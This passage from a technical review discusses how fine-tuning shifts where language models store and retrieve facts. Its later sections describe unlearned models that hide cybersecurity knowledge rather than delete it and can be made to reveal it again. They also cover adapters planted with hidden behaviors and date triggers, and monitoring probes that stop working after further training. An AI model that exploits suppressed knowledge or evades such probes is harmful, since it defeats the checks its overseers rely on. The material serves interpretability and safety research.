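Chen and colleagues tested the argument more directly. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, extracted the circuit from the result, and then started again from the original model, training only the components in that circuit. This clearly improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions, so the problem with the initial map was at least partly that it was made before fine-tuning. The method isn't practical as it stands, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first to identify which components to train.

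Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a fact. Chen and colleagues' result extends that finding to ordinary fine-tuning and offers a reason for it, at least for skills. The evidence that this holds generally is weaker, because the main comparison used one model and one way of choosing components.

### A thin wrapper over an existing ability

An older explanation for why later layers change is that the early and middle layers already do most of what a new task requires. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in models whose abilities they could specify in advance. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

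In the main task, a model that could count the letter "a" in a string had to learn to count "b" instead. Jain and colleagues could make the data contain a shortcut. If every training string has exactly one more "b" than "a", the model can keep counting "a" and add 1. It will then be right about a string with two of "a" and three of "b", but will answer 3 instead of 6 when there are two of "a" and six of "b". If the original ability is a function $f$, the fine-tuned model computes

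$$g(f(x))$$

where $g$ is a small added transformation, here "add 1". Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. When the old ability offered only such a shortcut, they could often find the wrapper in specific neurons or layers in the latter half of the model.

Three tests indicated that the old ability was still there. A linear probe could recover the original answer from the hidden states. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model perform the original task again and lose its ability to do the new one. Further training on the original data restored the old behavior within a few steps. Experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories supported this finding.

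The pruning result is the strongest of the three because a probe can recover information that a model no longer uses. Removing weights cannot easily create an ability to count, so the rest of the network must have retained it. But the experiment's design favored wrappers, because the data contained an easy shortcut and the fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate than pretraining, which encourages small changes.

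Later work found similar reuse in larger models, including in the object-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues studied in Llama-7B. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarizes several newer studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed which inputs activate an ability. When a model got worse at other tasks, it had usually kept the ability to do them, but the new training interfered with how prompts activated that ability.

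A thin wrapper near the output doesn't explain every case, however. Zhou's models that learned invented format codes came to depend more on changes in their early layers, and the new facts in Nief and colleagues' experiments often required fine-tuned weights at the subject too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) still treats the distinction between bringing out an existing ability and teaching a new one as a question for further experiments. A wrapper is a good explanation when the base model already computes something close to the required answer, but it can't explain how a model learns a fact it has never seen.

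### Training with and without written reasoning

The format of training examples can also change which layers matter. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on questions about invented entities, such as which of three people is tallest. One version of each model learned to give only the answer, while the other learned to write the intermediate steps first, such as each person's height.

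Both versions were trained on all the individual facts. The training questions that combined facts used only 90% of the entities, and the test questions used the other 10%. To answer the test questions, a model had to apply a procedure for combining facts to entities that had appeared in training only in individual facts.

| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest of three | 91% | 96% |
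| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
| Follow two links | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

In the answer-only models for comparison and sorting, causal tracing found the largest effects in layers 1 to 7, with smaller effects in deeper layers. On the comparison task, however, a probe had difficulty recovering the answer from early layers and recovered it most easily near the output. These results are compatible because the early states may carry the information the model needs to find the answer, while the answer itself forms later.

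When the models wrote the steps first, the probe could recover the answer at every depth, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern for comparison or sorting. In the link-following task, which only the model with written steps could do, the important states were in the middle and upper layers. So training with written steps didn't move the computation in a single direction. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that this training shifts computation from late layers to earlier, more distributed representations. Their conclusion fits the probe results better than the causal traces, in which the answer-only models already depended on early layers.

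The written steps also change the input. Once the model has written that the heights are 65, 72 and 68, it no longer has to retrieve them to choose the tallest person. Several tokens now carry useful information, so restoring any one of them may have little effect. This could explain the missing pattern even if both models retrieve a height in the same way. To check, one could ask both models the same question about a single height and trace only that step.

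The models' answers didn't always depend on their written steps during training. In comparison and sorting, the models for a time often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy later narrowed as the steps improved. A trace from the middle of training could therefore show a shortcut that the finished model relies on less.

### From controlled training to released models

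Developers usually change the data, the training method and the prompt format together, so identifying which change mattered requires controlled training rather than a comparison of a released base model with its descendant. In some models, Billa altered only the size of each layer's updates, which removed the upward trend. Comparing finished models could not have provided this evidence of a cause. Experimenters can also repeat a run with a different random seed, include an ability whose mechanism they know, or follow a circuit from one training step to the next.

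The models or training in these experiments often differ from those used in practice. Pengmei and colleagues' models never learned ordinary language, and Jain and colleagues built the shortcut into their data. Billa's experiments include no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning and used only Wikipedia text for training. Chen and colleagues worked with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but on narrow tasks with short answers.

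Changing only a model's size can reverse a result, as it did for sequential and parallel blocks in Billa's experiments. Billa tested only two sizes per family with equal updates, which is too few to project a trend to a model with 70 billion parameters. The experiments with small models are good evidence that a mechanism can occur, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs in large models.

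In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) compared the weights of released base models with those of their instruction-tuned and reasoning descendants. They looked at singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions. Post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor in every layer, which a simple theory of late change doesn't predict. The factor was larger for the attention output matrices in reasoning models. Late layers may still have changed more in other ways, since training can also rotate a matrix's main directions without altering how strongly it stretches its input along them. Which layers changed most therefore depends on which property of the weights one measures.

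Applying Billa's control to instruction tuning would connect these experiments to where answers arise. An experimenter could train one copy of a base model normally and another with equal updates until both follow instructions equally well, then compare their handoff layers on the same questions. If the handoff came later only in the normally trained copy, the uneven updates, rather than the task, would be the cause.

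## What a later location implies for reasoning, unlearning and monitoring

If fine-tuning did make a fact available at a later layer, the model would have fewer layers left in which to use it. This could matter for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. If John Lennon becomes available only at layer 28 of 32, four layers remain for the second lookup, and the weights that link him to Yoko Ono may be in layers the model has already passed. The delay hardly matters for "The capital of France is", where the retrieved fact is the answer.

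### Running out of layers

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. It used Patchscopes to read the hidden states of six Llama and Pythia models on two-step questions, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, "John Lennon" would typically become readable at the word "Imagine" at about layer 9, and "Yoko Ono" at the end of the prompt at about layer 13 or 14. On questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them, the average layers were about 12 and 17. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate name appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

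Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether a shortage of layers caused the failures. They saved a token's hidden state at a later layer, such as 20, then ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved state at the same token but an earlier layer, such as 8. In this example, layers 9 through 20 process the state a second time. For between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

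That is good evidence that some failed questions need only more processing, but luck could account for part of the success rate. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs of layers, and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked. A control with as many random changes would show how much of the result is luck. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, because it works only for some pairs of layers and they had no way to choose the right ones in advance.

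The order of the two steps is also less regular than these results suggest. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable before the answer, as expected. But on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues think early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. The model could also be guessing the answer from the question's wording. Biran and colleagues had tried to exclude this shortcut by dropping questions the model could answer with the song or the word "performer" removed. Under either explanation, back-patching might help by giving the model a second chance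 to select the right fact, even if the first step hadn't finished late.

Writing out the intermediate step largely removes the limit. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass as an ordinary token at layer 0, and every layer is available for the second lookup. A late location therefore limits a model most when it has to answer immediately. Reasoning models' final answers often become readable only near the last layers, but this matters less if the models write down the steps they need.

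### Facts that a model can state but not use

The layers where a model learns a new fact can determine which conclusions it can draw. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, distinguished two cases. A model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo should be able to say that people in his city speak Japanese, which requires recalling the new fact and then a known one. A model that learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, which requires recalling the known fact first.

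When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned only early layers, the model could draw the first kind of conclusion but not the second. Fine-tuning only late layers had the opposite result. So a new fact stored in late layers works poorly as the first step in a chain of lookups but well as the last.

Their explanation divides the model into three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights, upstream components supply them with the right input, and downstream components turn their output into the conclusion. To identify an informative component $C$, one puts its fine-tuned weights $W_C'$ into the original model and measures the gain in a reward $R$, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

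$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W_C'] - R$$

If the fine-tuned weights of one MLP raise the log-probability of "Japanese" from −5 to −3, that MLP scores 2. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn the upstream and downstream parts in pretraining, from text that states the implications of facts the models already know. Models that saw all the implications before the corresponding facts failed to generalize, which supports this argument.

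Later work on edited facts fits the same pattern. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that ROME edits worked best in early layers when a two-step question used the edited fact in its first step, and in late layers when it used the fact in its second. Since one layer can't suit both, the study inserted copies of the fact at several layers, such as 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found that in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, MLPs mattered for such questions in layers 0 to 10 and again around layers 17 to 22, although the second group could be doing something other than a lookup.

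The form of a fact may matter as much as its layer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used LoRA to change facts such as a person's citizenship in three models. The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts, but they answered only 30% of 213 questions that required a second lookup, such as who leads the person's new country. With their original facts, they had answered just over half.

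Shi then tested how early the second lookup needs its input by taking the model's ordinary state for a country from a sentence such as "This is about Japan" and inserting it at the end of the phrase that described the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this helped at layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Fine-tuning had barely changed the states at that phrase. Even at layer 24, they were closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before training.

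Inserting the ordinary state for the new entity into the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on fill-in questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the second lookup still worked but lacked a usable input. It is weaker evidence that the new fact was retrieved too late, because the fact might be missing from that phrase at every layer and appear only when the model is asked for it directly.

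Shi's remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the state after layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's ordinary state for the new entity. With this penalty and a second one that protected similar facts about other people, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the two-step questions, compared with 54% for its original facts. The first penalty applied at layer 24, but the states began to move toward the new entity at layer 8, so training on a late state can change much earlier ones.

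*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that facts learned in pretraining were more likely to support new inferences after fine-tuning if a linear readout could recover them beforehand. Recovery by a linear readout predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall the fact, even after controlling for how often the subject appears in text.

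The claim that a delay caused by fine-tuning would weaken reasoning is still an inference. These studies varied where a model learned a fact or where an experimenter inserted a state. None of them tracked a fact the model already knew, delayed its handoff through training, and then measured the model's performance on two-step questions.

### Reinforcement learning and access to stored facts

Some facts are stored in a model's weights but are hard to retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on biographies until they could reproduce the facts almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people. The models could answer almost no questions about the other half unless the pretraining data had presented the facts in varied ways. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a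 similar condition mathematically. Fine-tuning can make stored facts accessible without including each one in its examples, but only if those examples cover enough of the ways pretraining expressed each relation. A one-layer model has no later layer for retrieval to move to, so a model can gain or lose access to a fact without any change in the depth at which it is retrieved.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning improves access in this sense. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions about facts that probably never appeared in its pretraining data. They then tested it on facts that appear often in such data but that the model had failed to recall in three attempts. The test facts also involved different relations, so the training examples couldn't have supplied the answers.

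| Training on the same questions | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on given answers | 0.96% |
| One round of fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses | 2.40% |
| Repeated rounds, with new responses from the updated model | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning, with new responses before every update | 10.1% |

The model started at 0% because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions, so a few correct answers could have appeared by chance on a new attempt. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that chance explains little of the gain. The gain seems to come from the model repeatedly practicing on its own latest responses, since repeated supervised rounds did about as well as reinforcement learning. However, the model still failed to recall most of the test facts.

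Prompting can provide some of the same access. When asked directly what a medical code stands for, DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.7 percentage points lower than the reasoning model R1. When the prompt told both models to work through the code's hierarchy first, from chapter to section to code, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. V3 therefore had much of the knowledge but didn't retrieve it without that instruction. Writing out the hierarchy also puts the intermediate steps back into the input, so the gap can shrink without a change in where any single lookup happens.

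Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-32B with those of models post-trained from it, using the final token's state at each layer. The inputs were 100 questions about medical codes and the same facts written as statements, such as that code 87.15 is a contrast radiogram of the sinus. For the instruction-tuned model, the average cosine similarity to the base model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. For the version trained on R1's outputs, it was 0.808 and 0.892. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its representations of facts intact.

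The direction of the difference is consistent, but the measurement doesn't fully support the conclusion. A statement already contains the answer, so a model can represent it the same way after post-training whether or not it still stores the fact. At the end of a question, a model is also preparing a reply, and post-training changes how it does that. The comparison used released models, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues didn't replace any states. The result does fit Du and colleagues' finding that causal maps of factual statements barely change, and it gives no sign that facts move to later layers.

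### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge inside

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. A developer who checks only the model's answers can't tell whether unlearning deleted a fact or suppressed the answer near the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models trained with different methods to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

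The figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D, about as well as guessing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

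A high rank is good evidence that some knowledge survived, but it doesn't show that the model can produce the answer unaided. Phrasing can also make one option more probable than the others, so a model that never learned the material would be a useful comparison.

By comparing individual neurons before and after unlearning, Shone and Dunlap could see how the methods lowered the scores. 凤凰网 describes two mechanisms.

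| | Disruption triggered by the topic | Suppression near the output |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Cybersecurity text sets off a change that disturbs the model's internal computation | The answer seems to form partway through the layers, and late layers then push it down |
| What the neurons show | Activity that works like a backdoor, with the topic as its trigger | Neurons that are active on all text become 3 to 50 times as active, and in one method hundreds of times |
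| Where it appears | Methods that look most successful on the ordinary test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR |

Suppression near the output changes the model's answer late without moving the fact. A logit lens could show the right answer in the middle layers and a different one at the end. A study that recorded only the commitment layer would find that the model settled on its final answer late, and might miss that the original answer had formed much earlier. With disruption by topic, the lens may never show the answer, because the computation that normally produces it has failed, even though the weights still contain the fact. In several of the models, small interventions on the network brought suppressed answers back to first place, which is stronger evidence than a lens reading that the knowledge had survived.

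Changing the questions can reveal the same weakness without access to the model's internals. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered such facts in up to 84.3% of tests, which is the highest rate rather than a typical one. Suppression can still be useful against casual misuse, but it gives less protection than deletion if someone can change the prompts or the weights.

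### Finding hidden behavior through reused neurons

Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons for the functions they acquired in pretraining. A description of a neuron in the base model may therefore remain useful for monitoring fine-tuned versions of that model. They tested this idea on 68 LoRA adapters, of which 58 had a hidden behavior, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but never reveals. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each model without knowing how its developers had trained it.

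The auditor identified 40% of the hidden behaviors from the models' outputs alone. When it could also push a model's states along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it identified 61%. Adding information about which neurons had changed raised this to 75%. One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron information found it in all three attempts.

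This supports the claim that neurons keep their functions, at least where training is narrow. Adapters that teach a single behavior probably leave more noticeable changes than general post-training does. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the auditor's answers using descriptions of the training, which wouldn't exist for an unknown model. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

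### Rechecking a monitor after training

Developers can place a probe at one layer of a model to detect problems such as deception or dangerous requests. If they then train the model further, the probe may stop working. The advice to recheck it is partly an inference, since none of these studies tracked a probe's error rate while training moved a handoff layer. But Du and colleagues found direct evidence that transfer can fail, as the refusal direction did not carry over from the base model to Llama Instruct, although the truth probe did.

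A probe can fail after fine-tuning even if the information stays at the same layer and in the same direction. Suppose the probe flags requests that score above 2, and in the base model dangerous requests score 3 and harmless ones score 1. If fine-tuning shrinks these scores to 1.8 and 0.6, the probe still scores dangerous requests higher than harmless ones, but it flags none of them. Lowering the threshold would fix this. If both kinds of request scored 1.2, no threshold would separate them, and developers would have to train a new probe or look for the information at another layer.

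General similarity between the two models does little to show that a probe will still work. With a cosine similarity of 0.966, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the new state can still have a component at right angles to the original state that is about 26% of the new state's length. That could be enough to remove the signal from a probe that reads a single direction.

An edit to a hidden state can fail if fine-tuning changes the layer at which attention moves information from the subject to the last token. Suppose a developer corrects a fact by editing the last token's hidden state at layer 18, and the subject's information arrives there at layer 17. If fine-tuning delays that arrival to layer 20, attention will bring in the old information after the edit, which may override the correction. If the developer edits the subject's hidden state instead, the risk is that the information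 moves earlier, because later tokens may already have read the original state.

| Tool | Measurements to repeat on the new model |
|---|---|
| Probe | Accuracy at every layer on new labeled examples, and the rates of missed cases and false alarms at the old threshold |
| Lens | Readings from the old lens and from one fitted to the new model, on the same text, tracking the answer word as well as the first word of the reply |
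| Edit to a hidden state | Success and side effects at several layers, together with the swap that locates the handoff |
| Unlearning test | The same facts in several question formats, with the probability of the full answer as well as the chosen letter |

The checks should use the deployed model's chat template, because the template alone can change the layer-by-layer readings. They should also include text on the subjects that the training targeted. A probe validated only on ordinary conversation could pass every test on an unlearned model and still fail on cybersecurity text, where the topic would trigger a disruption that changes the states the probe reads.
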